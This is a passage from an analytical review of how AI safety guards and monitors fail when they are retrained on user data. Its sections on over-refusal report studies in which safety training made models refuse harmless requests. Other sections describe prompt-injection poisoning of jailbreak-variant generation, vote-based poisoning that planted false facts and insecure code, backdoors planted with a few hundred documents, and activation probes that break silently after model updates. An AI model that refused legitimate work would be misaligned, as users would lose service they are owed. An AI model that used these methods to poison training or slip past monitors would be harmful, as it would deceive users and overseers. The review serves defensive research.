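The defender starts with 300 jailbreaks from each of three methods and turns each set into 1,000 variants, or about 3.3 per jailbreak. Adding 3,000 harmless questions gives a training set of 6,000 examples. The attacker poisons 18 of the jailbreaks, which produce about 60 variants, or 1% of the training set. The 1% is an upper limit because the attack on the variant-writing model sometimes fails.

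Proliferation gives the attacker more examples but does not increase their share of the attack data here, because it multiplies everyone's jailbreaks equally. The attacker's 18 submissions are 2% of the 900 jailbreaks, and the variants made from them are about 2% of the 3,000. The share could be much larger if the attacker's submission is the only example of a new method that a company has seen. In Peng and colleagues' set-up, all 1,000 variants for that method would then come from that submission.

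Proliferation also lets an attacker add text to the training data that they could not get in by submitting it directly. If someone sends a chatbot an ordinary question about contract law, the monitor probably won't flag it, so the question won't enter the training data as an attack. Huang and colleagues got around this with prompt injection, which is hiding instructions in text that a language model will process. The instructions in their poisoned jailbreaks caused the variant-writing model to produce harmless questions on a subject the attacker chose. The system labelled these questions as attacks because it gave that label to every variant of a jailbreak.

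The retrained guard then blocked 98% of harmless exam questions on professional law. In separate runs, the researchers targeted econometrics (96% blocked), international law (75%), machine learning (73%) and high school biology (47%). On average, the guard blocked 77.8% of questions on the targeted subjects, compared with 4.7% on other subjects. Without poisoning, the guard blocked almost none of these questions.

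The effect sometimes spread to related subjects, especially when the target was econometrics. In other cases it was narrow. A guard poisoned to block ordinary programming tasks blocked all of those in the test but no general questions. Another blocked 95% of harmless questions mentioning ChatGPT but fewer than 12% of those mentioning the assistants Claude or Gemini. A company could have a commercial reason to try this against a competitor.

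Huang and colleagues also showed that the same channel can raise the guard's false negative rate.

The attack was much weaker without prompt injection. The researchers tried simpler changes, such as rewriting jailbreaks to mention the targeted product. With these changes and a poisoning rate of 1%, the guard blocked only 6% to 9.5% of harmless questions about the product. If the prankster's jailbreaks about invoice disputes had a similar effect, the toll company would block some of its honest customers, but far from all of them.

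### Two defences for the variant-writing step

Huang and colleagues first tested a screening model that checks each submitted jailbreak before the variant-writing model receives it. The screening model wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean jailbreaks and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones. The miss rate rose to 24.1% for the attack on programming tasks.

At the average miss rate, about 2 of the 18 poisoned jailbreaks would get past the screen. They would produce around six variants, or 0.1% of the training set, and the researchers did not test whether so few could do any harm. An attacker could get 18 past the screen by submitting about 175, but a company might notice so many similar submissions.

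Removing the hidden instructions from a jailbreak and keeping the rest worked poorly. Among the cases that the screening model correctly caught, the clean-up deleted the whole text in 35% and left traces of the injected instructions in 56%. A company with plenty of other examples would do better to discard the suspicious submission.

The second defence used Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, to write the variants. SecAlign did not follow the hidden instructions, and the guard's false positive rate on professional law questions fell from 98% to 0%. The researchers tested this defence on only one subject.

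All of these tests used fixed attacks that the researchers wrote by hand. Huang and colleagues expect attackers who adapt to the defence to do better, and they cite other studies that broke both detectors and Meta SecAlign. The 0% result is therefore good evidence that this defence stops the attack they tested, but weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows which model writes the variants and can keep trying.

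Huang and colleagues think a specialised paraphrasing model would be harder to hijack but would probably write worse variants. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, variants from a weaker model led to a weaker guard. Huang and colleagues do not say how well the guard trained with Meta SecAlign's variants stopped new jailbreaks.

A company could also train on attacks from its own testing instead of outside submissions, as OpenAI did for its Atlas browser agent. Outsiders could not then hide instructions in the examples this way, but the company would learn nothing from attacks its testing missed.

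### Learning from a mixture of helpful and hostile users

Rating buttons let outsiders control the labels as well as the messages. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, an early study of this problem, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated a classifier that learns from users who mark messages as safe or unsafe. Some of the users were trolls who deliberately gave wrong labels.

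Each classifier trained on only 200 messages, about ten from each user. The error rate was 4% when every user was honest and 31% when half the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

The researchers tried to remove the bad labels automatically. They trained models on part of the data and used them to predict the labels of the rest. Discarding every label that disagreed with the prediction reduced the error rate to 19%. A better method first dropped all the data from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, then discarded the remaining suspicious labels one by one. This reduced the error rate to 12%, compared with 8% when the researchers, who knew which users were trolls, removed all the trolls' data.

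Looking at each user's whole record helps because one wrong label could be an honest mistake, while seven wrong labels out of ten probably are not. The filter also discarded some good data, but it raised the error rate only from 4% to 5% when all the users were honest.

None of the filters helped against trolls who submitted only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. Training on everything without a filter gave an error rate of 21%, and the three filters based on a user's whole record raised it to between 28% and 38%. The filters relied on models trained on much the same data, which contained no correctly labelled examples of these difficult messages. An attacker who reports well-disguised jailbreaks as false alarms would create the same problem for a guard.

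Ju and colleagues also studied real conversations with Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3. Paid workers judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. Many of the other poor messages were off topic or nonsensical, so the simulated users, half trolls and half helpers, were probably much more hostile than BlenderBot's actual users. As in the simulation, the researchers identified poor messages more accurately when they also considered the same person's other messages.

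### One user's votes

Users of a commercial assistant can normally choose a prompt and vote on the answer, but unlike Ju and colleagues' trolls, they cannot write the answer themselves. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one such user could change what a model presents as fact.

The attacker writes a prompt that leads the model to sometimes give a true statement and sometimes a false one. They give the false statement a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down. The next round of training makes the false statement more likely, and the attacker hopes it will also appear when other people ask about the subject normally.

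The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each training set combined 200 examples from the attacker with 1,800 from a public collection of feedback on general questions. The researchers constructed the attacker's votes to resemble the logs of a real service.

In one experiment, the attacker tried to make the model accept claims about an animal that does not exist. Before the attack, the model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had also included the question they expected other people to ask.

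| Attacker's aim | Attacker's access | False or insecure option chosen in multiple-choice questions | False or insecure answers to open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up animal | Prompts and votes | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | Little change |
| Made-up animal | Direct access to the training data | 97% | 93% |
| False financial news | Prompts and votes | 81%, up from 34% | Little change |
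| Insecure code | Prompts and votes | 53% | 60% |

Hillel and colleagues obtained the 97% figure by putting the false answers directly into the training data, to find out how much the training method could change the model under ideal conditions. The figure does not show what an ordinary user could achieve.

Answers to open-ended questions matter more in practice, because people rarely ask an assistant to choose between two statements. In most of the tests on the made-up animal and the false news, the model went back to its original answers on open-ended questions, even when the attacker supplied 40% of the training examples. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. However, one user would be very unlikely to supply half of a large company's feedback unnoticed.

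The insecure code is more worrying. The attacker rewarded programs that switched off a check on whether a web connection is genuine, and the retrained model did this in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than replacing what it knows with a new claim. Many programmers switch off this check while testing, so the model had probably seen code that does this often in its original training.

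The size of the effect also depended heavily on the training method. The results above come from KTO, which learns from separate good and bad ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of only 11% on multiple-choice questions about the made-up animal and 5% on open-ended ones. They describe this as comparable to the KTO results, but it is much smaller than 51% or 65%. This shows that the attack can work with more than one training method, though the effect with DPO may be too small to matter.

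The model's general abilities hardly changed in these experiments, so a company that ran only a standard knowledge test would probably have approved the poisoned version.

Hillel and colleagues also checked whether stronger models could be led to produce the false statement. GPT-5 produced it 43% of the time, so the first step of the attack does not require a weak model. They did not retrain GPT-5 on the resulting votes.

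### Whether honest users dilute the poison

Two hundred votes are 10% of a 2,000-example training set but a tiny fraction of the feedback a popular assistant receives. The smaller share protects the assistant only if an attacker's success depends on their share of the data rather than on the number of examples they contribute.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depended mostly on the total number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made each model write gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models'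 training text. An attack with 100 documents failed.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters. The backdoor in that case made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

This is strong evidence against relying on a dataset's size for protection. However, Souly and colleagues' attacker writes whole training examples, including the answers, and someone who can only vote cannot do this. Clean text is also less likely to correct a backdoor than to correct most false claims, because if the chosen phrase never appears in honest data, no honest example shows the model how to respond to it correctly.

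Souly and colleagues found that training on clean data after the attack slowly weakened one of their backdoors, by an amount that depended on how they had planted it. A company that keeps retraining might therefore undo some of the damage over time, if the attacker doesn't keep adding more.

Hillel and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, though it had already chosen it 34% of the time before the attack. The ordinary examples came from a general collection, and the experiment included no honest users who asked about the same news and voted for the correct answer. On a real service, an attacker would probably face such users on a popular subject but not on an obscure one.

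*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes the first study to try poisoning the human feedback used in reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr corrupted the reward model, the part of the system that learns to score answers, but they needed so many poisoned examples that the attack might be impractical. Reinforcement learning may be harder to poison than training directly on votes, though the review leaves the reason for this resistance as an open question.

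These results suggest that correctly labeled data protects a model best when it covers the same subject as the poisoned data. Suppose the toll company trains its guard on 60 harmless invoice questions that an attacker has mislabeled as attacks. Thousands of harmless questions about the weather may do little to correct the error, but several hundred correctly labeled invoice questions should help. A company that trains only on flagged messages may have few such questions.

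Even harmless training data similar to users' messages may not protect a guard from poisoning. Huang and colleagues used poisoning to make a guard block many ordinary chatbot questions, although its training set contained 3,000 harmless questions from the same source. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the guard blocked 39% to 50% of harmless messages across four collections, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% without poisoning.

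### How an attack might fare against a real company

The poisoning rates in these experiments are plausible for only some companies. The toll company's guard catches about 15 attacks a day, so one person could easily write most of its attack data. A large AI company receives many more attacks and can choose which ones to train on, so an attacker would probably need to find a new kind of jailbreak that the company has few other examples of.

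Bursztein's recommended limit on each user's contributions would also make voting attacks harder. With a limit of five votes per account, the attacker in the main experiments would need 40 accounts to cast 200 votes. Hillel and colleagues did not test such a limit. Ju and colleagues' filter might catch some of these accounts, but it could miss false votes about a made-up animal, because other users' data would offer little to check them against.

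The absence of human reviewers probably matters most in the prompt injection experiments. Huang and colleagues used a language model to check that each poisoned submission was harmful and still aimed at the same harm as the original jailbreak. It classified 97% of the poisoned jailbreaks as harmful, compared with 90% of the clean ones. A person making the same check might well approve them too, since they really are jailbreaks.

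A person who read the finished variants would have a much easier task, because an ordinary question about contract law looks out of place in a list of attacks. If 60 of the 3,000 variants are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the variants for harmful content but did not test this. They also point out that a strict filter could remove the unusual variants that make proliferation useful.

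Reviewers would find the feedback attacks harder to spot. Someone checking Hillel and colleagues' data for insecure code would need to know why the program was unsafe, and a thumbs-up doesn't reveal the voter's motive. But the prompts look odd because they ask the model to choose between two answers at random. A company could exclude votes on such conversations, although an attacker might find a more natural way to get the same mixture of answers.

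The models in these experiments are also much smaller than the leading assistants. Souly and colleagues' results give little reason to think that size alone protects a model, but the largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters. Deployed guards are closer in size to those researchers have tested, because companies want them to be fast and cheap to run. So the experiments on guards are probably a better guide to current practice than those on assistants.

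It is also unclear how long the damage would last. Huang and colleagues measured the guard after one poisoned update, and Ju and colleagues left repeated learning for future work. A guard that blocks 98% of law questions will flag many of them in the following days. If people review those flags, the company can use the correctly labelled questions to repair the guard in the next round. Under self-training, the mistaken flags become new examples of attacks, so the attacker doesn't have to submit anything more to sustain the damage.

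## Measurements of safety behaviour from one retraining to the next

Most of the poisoning experiments tested a guard only before and after a single update. The security company Sangfor has published scores for seven successive versions of a guard that screened real customer traffic. Ming and colleagues retrained it six times between April and June 2026, each time to stop a threat the current version had let through.

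### Six rounds at Sangfor

A round begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm a new threat. They learn about new jailbreak styles from customers, their own attack tests, research papers and security forums. They learn about new kinds of harmful content mostly from customers, such as a bank whose users were getting requests for gambling help past the guard.

The system also looks for unfamiliar subjects. It turns each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures the average distance to the ten most similar training examples. It then groups the conversations with unusually high distances. Once a group has at least 30 conversations, staff review it and decide whether it shows a new harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise. They may never see a rare threat this way, because it may appear in too few conversations to trigger a review.

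Sangfor uses language models to generate new training data rather than simply adding the caught messages. Staff describe the threat and supply at least 30 examples, from which the models produce about 4,000 new messages, half of them harmful. For a jailbreak style, the models derive rewriting rules and apply them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000. For a new kind of harm, they imitate the examples and also write harmless messages on the same subject. The gambling set includes warnings against gambling, so a guard that blocked every mention of gambling would wrongly block those warnings.

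The current guard then helps select the training data. It classifies each new example eight times, and an example counts as hard if the guard is ever wrong or if its average confidence is 80% or less. The system keeps every hard example. For the label the guard handles better (harmful or harmless), it also adds up to one easy example for every two hard ones, and for the other label, up to one for every four.

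Sangfor trains each new version from the original base model on the examples kept from all rounds. A version can go live if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If a version fails and its score on the new threat is below 90, the system generates more data. If it fails with a score of 90 or above, the system adds a stage of reinforcement learning that penalises missed harms more heavily than false positives. Staff take over after two failures. This happened with only one of 15 threats, an attack in a language for which the models generated poor training data.

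Ming and colleagues report detailed results for six of the threats:

| Version | Threat added | F1 on that threat, previous version | F1 on that threat, this version | F1 on OpenAI's moderation test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | None | – | – | 77.00 |
| v1 | Requests in classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 77.32 |
| v2 | False claims about territory | 24.62 | 98.98 | 78.17 |
| v3 | Dangerous safety advice | 70.00 | 99.21 | 77.75 |
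| v4 | Help with gambling | 59.97 | 98.61 | 73.76 |
| v5 | Harmful requests framed as role play | 87.33 | 98.44 | 76.95 |
| v6 | Requests disguised as equations | 68.67 | 97.00 | 76.76 |

The largest gain was on false claims about territory, where the score rose from 21.56 in v0 to 98.98 in v2. One such message asked about hot pot in Chongqing as though the Chinese city belonged to South Korea. The guard still scored 99.12 on this threat in v6. But training on one threat helped only a little with others. The score on requests disguised as equations rose from 57.95 to 68.67 over five rounds, then to 97.00 when the guard was trained on them.

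These gains are probably larger than they would be on ordinary traffic, because Sangfor drew its test sets largely from the guard's own mistakes. On three more independent sets, which reproduce published attacks, the guard's scores rose from 71–82 to 92–97. However, these sets contain only harmful messages, so a guard that blocked everything would score 100.

v6 did better than v0 on five of six general benchmarks and slightly worse on the sixth, OpenAI's moderation set. The score on that set fell by four points in the gambling round and mostly recovered in the next. Ming and colleagues do not explain the drop. Their published release rule covers only earlier threats, so a drop on a general benchmark would not block a release.

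The rule also compares each candidate only with the version before it. A guard that lost 4 points on an old threat in each of five rounds would pass every time and end up 20 points worse. This did not happen to Sangfor's guard, whose score on classical Chinese fell by only 0.4 points between v1 and v6.

In the role-play round, the reinforcement learning stage improved the guard's scores on all five threats it had trained on, but lowered its score on requests disguised as equations from 73.19 to 68.67. The guard had not yet trained on that threat, so the release test did not include it and the release rule could not detect the drop.

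### Training only on the guard's failures

Ming and colleagues also tested what happens when a guard trains only on the new examples that the previous version got wrong or was unsure about. They compared several selections from the same batch. For gambling, the results were:

| New examples used | Number | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (v0) | – | 42.58% | 17.79% | 52.42 |
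| Whole batch | 4,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.32 |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 89.92% | 8.77% | 90.06 |
| Sangfor's mix | 2,740 | 98.88% | 1.50% | 98.61 |
| Mix with the proportions of easy examples swapped | 2,980 | 96.64% | 8.02% | 94.00 |

The guard trained only on hard examples was better than v0 and had half its false positive rate. But its F1 score was 8.6 points lower than that of the guard trained on Sangfor's mix. It missed more gambling requests and wrongly flagged 35 of the 399 harmless test messages, compared with 6 for the guard trained on the mix.

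About 1,520 of the hard examples were harmful and 560 were harmless, because v0 had let most gambling requests through. Judging by the size of each selection, Sangfor's mix added about 280 easy harmless examples and the swapped version added 140. The false positive rate was 8.77% with no easy harmless examples, 8.02% with 140 and 1.50% with 280. This suggests that easy harmless examples reduce false positives, although the selections also contained different numbers of harmful examples. A company that trains only on flagged inputs leaves out easy harmless examples.

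The role-play results are less clear. Ming and colleagues report a loss of 9.1 points from using only hard examples, and their overall range of 8 to 9 points comes from this figure. But the published detection and false positive rates imply an F1 score of about 94, not the reported 89.37, which would make the loss about 5 points. The reported F1 score is identical to the detection rate, so one of them may be a copying error. Swapping the proportions of easy examples lowered the score by only 1.2 points on role play, compared with 4.6 on gambling.

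The ablation tests almost directly whether selecting failures harms a guard, because the researchers changed how they selected examples but kept the training method the same. It still differs from training on flagged inputs in ordinary use, since the examples were synthetic and the system had checked their labels. The experiment therefore did not include attackers or careless reviewers.

### Harms that did not look unusual

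AdaptiveGuard, the guard from the Transurban project, uses a novelty score to select its training inputs. In Sangfor's comparison, the detector did not flag false claims about territory or dangerous safety advice, so AdaptiveGuard never trained on them. Its F1 scores on these threats stayed at 18.80 and 70.05, respectively.

One piece of dangerous advice was to turn on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas. It used ordinary language and would share many words with a harmless warning about gas leaks. By contrast, Yang and colleagues had tested their detector on jailbreaks with unusual forms, such as encoded text.

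Even on Sangfor's other four threats, the detector marked only 20% to 60% of the examples. Ming and colleagues gave AdaptiveGuard the full training batch for these threats, so its results on them are probably better than they would have been under its own selection rule.

A similar problem appears in *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of classifiers for toxic online comments. When the researchers compared newer comments with older ones from the Civil Comments collection, a measure of overall changes in wording stayed far below its alarm threshold. Yet the share of comments attacking people's identity had risen by 3.25 percentage points, and the classifier missed more toxic comments. The researchers could detect both changes only because people had already labelled the comments.

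### Choosing examples for an update

Xin and colleagues also compared two ways to choose 800 comments for updating the classifier. One focused on likely errors and uncertain cases, including harmless comments that the classifier was likely to flag. The other took a random sample with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments.

On Civil Comments, the targeted selection raised the share of toxic comments caught from 84.5% to 87.8%, while the random sample raised it to 85.0%. The published accuracy figures imply that the targeted update left the false positive rate at about 21%.

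The second test used DynaHate, which includes examples people wrote to fool classifiers. The targeted selection raised detection from 71.1% to 85.2%, but the implied false positive rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%. The researchers had adjusted the threshold after training to aim for 85% detection, so some of the gain may come from flagging more text overall.

It is hard to tell whether targeted or random selection of the data worked better. Both evaluations on Civil Comments should have used the same test comments, but the published figures imply that half the comments were toxic in the targeted evaluation and only a third in the random one. The evidence that updating helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that either way of choosing the data was better.

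Regular retraining can also work without new human labels. Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector every week and tested each version on the following week's messages. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 99.8% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for a detector trained only on the first month's messages. The result was the same whether they retrained it on correct labels or on its own.

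Self-training worked much better here than in the hospital simulations, probably because the detector was accurate from the start and produced few false labels. But Piet and colleagues compared the versions at the same false positive rate, and a company that kept its old threshold after retraining might see a different one.

### When the model beneath a monitor changes

Retraining an assistant can also break a monitor that nobody has changed. Some monitors are probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the assistant's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a message. Retraining the assistant changes those numbers, but the probe still applies the same rule to them as before.

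*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that fine-tuning often made probes less reliable, especially probes for private information. Probes that detected whether a model was refusing or complying were more stable. Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, mostly left the probes working.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding noise to a toxicity classifier's numerical inputs reduced its performance to the level of guessing. The classifier was still highly confident in 72% of its mistakes, so a company that monitored only average confidence could miss the failure.

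Sahoo and colleagues simulated a model update by adding random noise to a vector of 896 numbers, rather than updating a model. They describe the change as 2%, but noise of that size in each number moves the whole vector by about 60% of its length. The experiment shows how a classifier can fail without warning, but not how often real updates cause this.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes on 16 real updates to public models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both the probe and the threshold fixed when they updated the model. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 main comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven.

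The largest increase in the probe's false positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions. At the toll company, that would mean about 1,500 harmless messages flagged per day instead of 100.

AUROC, a common accuracy measure, barely reflected the problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but more harmless inputs cross a fixed threshold. In the Mistral case, AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. None of the 18 comparisons counted as a failure under the criteria Duan used, which rely on AUROC.

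Missing harmful prompts is more dangerous than raising false alarms. When Shire and Kim replaced one instruction-trained version of Mistral with the next, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC again hardly changed. The probe would have flagged fewer prompts, which a company could easily mistake for a drop in abuse.

Eight of the ten large increases in false positives occurred in the first group of comparisons, where most updates turned a base model into an assistant. A data flywheel usually updates an existing assistant, so it more closely resembles the second group. In that group, four later training steps for assistants changed the false positive rate by at most 22%. But the groups also differed in how the researchers presented prompts to the models, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

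### Harmless fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on ordinary instruction data, unrelated to safety, can make it more likely to answer harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) confirms this and finds that fine-tuning also makes safety test results less consistent. A small difference in results between two versions may therefore be noise.

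Fine-tuning on some harmless examples damages a model's safety much more than fine-tuning on others. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples, chosen to change its parameters in much the same way as harmful ones would. Attacks then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists or maths questions, which there would be no reason for a content filter to remove.

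Reddy and colleagues applied a similar method to a collection of about 939,000 training examples. Removing the 20% that pushed a model most strongly towards unsafe answers reduced the success of one type of attack by up to 22% and mostly preserved the model's other abilities. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) instead links the damage to the similarity between the new data and the model's original safety training data.

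Guard models may have the same weakness. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 ordinary instruction examples. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful test prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards. The refusal rate for another guard, WildGuard, fell from 35% to 5%.

The test used only 20 harmful prompts, and WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one. Hossain and colleagues counted refusals by searching for keywords. After the update, none of Granite Guardian's answers was a clear refusal or harmful help. It may have stopped giving usable verdicts because the new data taught it to behave like a general assistant. That would still be a serious failure, but a company could easily notice it. Training a guard on labelled messages would not necessarily cause this failure.

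Keyword counts can also exaggerate the loss of refusals. According to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), they miss more refusals after fine-tuning because the model's style changes. The paper uses a separate language model to judge refusals instead. It also tests models on 350 harmless prompts to distinguish a safer model from one that refuses more of everything.

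### Refusals of harmless requests

Training on harmful requests can cause the opposite problem, making an assistant refuse too much. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a model trained on harmful requests paired with refusals learns to associate refusing with everything those requests have in common, including harmless words and phrases. The prankster's jailbreaks about invoice disputes could therefore affect an assistant as well as a guard.

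In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), two models resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts after safety training, and a smaller one resisted more than 75%. But the models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded toxic. The smallest model's probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10% during the early and middle stages of training. A company that stops training as soon as its model blocks a new attack could release it at one of those stages.

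The two studies are good evidence that safety training can make models refuse more harmless requests, although neither used prompts that a deployed monitor had flagged. Training on flagged prompts could make the effect stronger or weaker, depending on whether the company labels the monitor's false positives correctly.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to add useful harmless examples to the training data. The model writes four answers to each harmless prompt that looks like a jailbreak. If at least one answer is not a refusal, it becomes the training example. An 8-billion-parameter model gave such an answer for 91% of the prompts tried.

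The method leaves out the other 9% of the prompts, which the model refused all four times. These are probably the prompts for which it most needs a good example. A person or another model could write the missing answers, which would cost more but would not require the model to be able to give a good answer already.

### Bad examples with warnings attached

A company might also save the bad answers that its monitors catch and train an assistant on them with warnings attached. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested this with insecure computer code. One version of a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the code without a warning, and another was trained on it with labels such as "DO NOT USE".

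The original model wrote insecure code in 16.7% of tests. This rose to 83.3% after training without warnings and to 76.7% after training with them. The model trained with warnings also copied the warning text into every answer. It had learned to write the warning together with the insecure code rather than to avoid the code.

Judging from the percentages, each condition probably had about 30 answers, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the warnings. The warnings may also prevent other kinds of harm. Reddy and colleagues describe work by Betley and colleagues in which training on insecure code made models give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. This did not happen when the training data presented the code as educational.

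The risk is greatest when training teaches a model to reproduce bad answers. A guard model normally learns to give a label such as "unsafe", so it can train on bad answers without learning to write them. Engineers can also show an assistant a harmful request but train it only to produce the refusal. In Enkhbayar's experiment, training on secure code reduced the rate of insecure code to 10%.

### Separating the effect of flagged data from the effect of retraining

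Ordinary fine-tuning can also alter safety behaviour, so a change measured after an update may not have been caused by the flagged inputs. The direction of the change can help identify the cause. Safety training is more typically what makes a model refuse more harmless requests, while almost any fine-tuning can make it refuse less often. But one update can have both effects, and a single average score may not show them.

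In a more controlled comparison, Shire and Kim fine-tuned the same base model for the same number of steps on either general instructions or one of two collections of safety data. They then measured how far each update moved an unchanged probe's false positive rate from its target.

After 100 steps on general instructions, the rate in a typical layer was off by a factor of about 1.4. With the two safety collections, it was off by factors of about 4.6 and 6.7. The collection that produced the 6.7 figure overlapped with the test prompts, so 4.6 is more reliable. Running the original model on different hardware changed the rate by less than 0.3%, which rules out hardware as the main cause.

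The type of data therefore mattered much more in this experiment than retraining itself. However, the researchers used only one base model and ready-made safety collections, and they measured a probe rather than the model's own refusals. With every collection, the changes were larger after 25 steps than after 100, so a smaller update is not necessarily safer.

A company could run a similar comparison on its own system. The toll company, for example, might train one candidate guard on 115 flagged messages and another on 115 randomly chosen ones. Both would start from the same version of the guard, and staff would check all the labels by hand. The company would then compare both candidates with the current guard on attacks and ordinary customer messages. Changes in both candidates probably come from retraining itself, while changes in only the first suggest an effect of the flagged data. Engineers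 would need to repeat the training several times, because two guards trained on the same messages can still differ by chance.

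## Recommender systems: simulations and field studies of feedback loops

Few researchers have followed a safety monitor through many rounds of retraining, but many have studied a similar cycle in recommender systems, the programs that pick which videos, songs or products to show each person. A recommender learns from what people click, play or buy, and they can click only on what it shows them, so it has the same selective labels problem as a monitor, with clicks in place of reviewers' labels. If a music service never offers a listener jazz, its logs contain no evidence of whether she would like it, and the next version has no more basis for offering it than the last one had.

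Recommenders are easier to study than deployment monitors. Anyone can download a million film ratings, whereas companies rarely publish flagged messages. A platform can also show different lists to randomly chosen groups of users and compare what they do next.

### Simulated users who follow the ranking

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users who each chose one item per step while ten new items arrived. The recommender either trained once and then ran for 50 steps, or retrained on all the data so far at each of 90 steps. They ran each condition with ten random seeds and several recommendation methods.

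The simulation paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two users who each pick ten items and share five score 5/15, or 33%. It compared these scores with those of the same users under an ideal recommender that knew the true value of every item to every user. When the recommender was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, with no benefit to them. Users who got the least value from their choices had generally become the most similar to the users they were paired with.

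The result depends on how much the simulated users trust the ranking. Each user multiplies an item's apparent value by n^−0.8, where n is its place in the list, and picks the item with the highest product. An item in tenth place has to look about 6.3 times as good as the one in first place to be chosen over it. Yet these users already know, on average, 98% of what an item is worth to them, so they can learn very little from a recommendation. Real customers don't know most of a large catalogue. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that retraining makes people's choices more alike than it is that people gain nothing in return.

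In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started with about a million real ratings that 6,040 people gave to 3,706 films. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender on the data, had simulated users accept some of its suggestions, and added those films to the data with estimated ratings. All three algorithms they tested recommended increasingly popular films, and the share of the catalogue recommended to at least one user shrank.

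To see how the bias builds up, suppose recommended films have on average 500 more ratings than the films in the data, and each of the 6,040 users adds one rating. The average popularity in the data then rises by 6,040 × 500/1,006,249, or about 3 ratings. The change is small, but the next round of recommendations starts from the higher average. The formal argument assumes that recommended films are always more popular than those in the existing data, so it doesn't prove that a loop must favour hits, though three common algorithms did favour them in the experiment.

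In this simulation, the chance of accepting a film depends only on its rank, so someone who dislikes blockbusters accepts one as readily as a fan would. The simulation also didn't include a recommender that stopped retraining for comparison. The recorded tastes of women, who were 28% of the users, moved further from their starting point than those of men. Mansoury and colleagues stress that these are changes in the data about people, not in what people like.

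### When interests run away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let the simulated user's interests themselves change. An interest is a number μ, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^−μ), which is 50% when μ is 0. A click moves the interest by a fixed step δ, and ignoring the item moves it by the same amount in the other direction. If p is the chance of a click, the expected change each time the item appears is

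δ(2p − 1).

With μ = 1 and δ = 0.01, p is 73% and the interest rises by 0.0046 on average. With μ = −1, it falls by the same amount. Mild likes and dislikes therefore tend to become extreme. The researchers call an interest degenerate if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it began.

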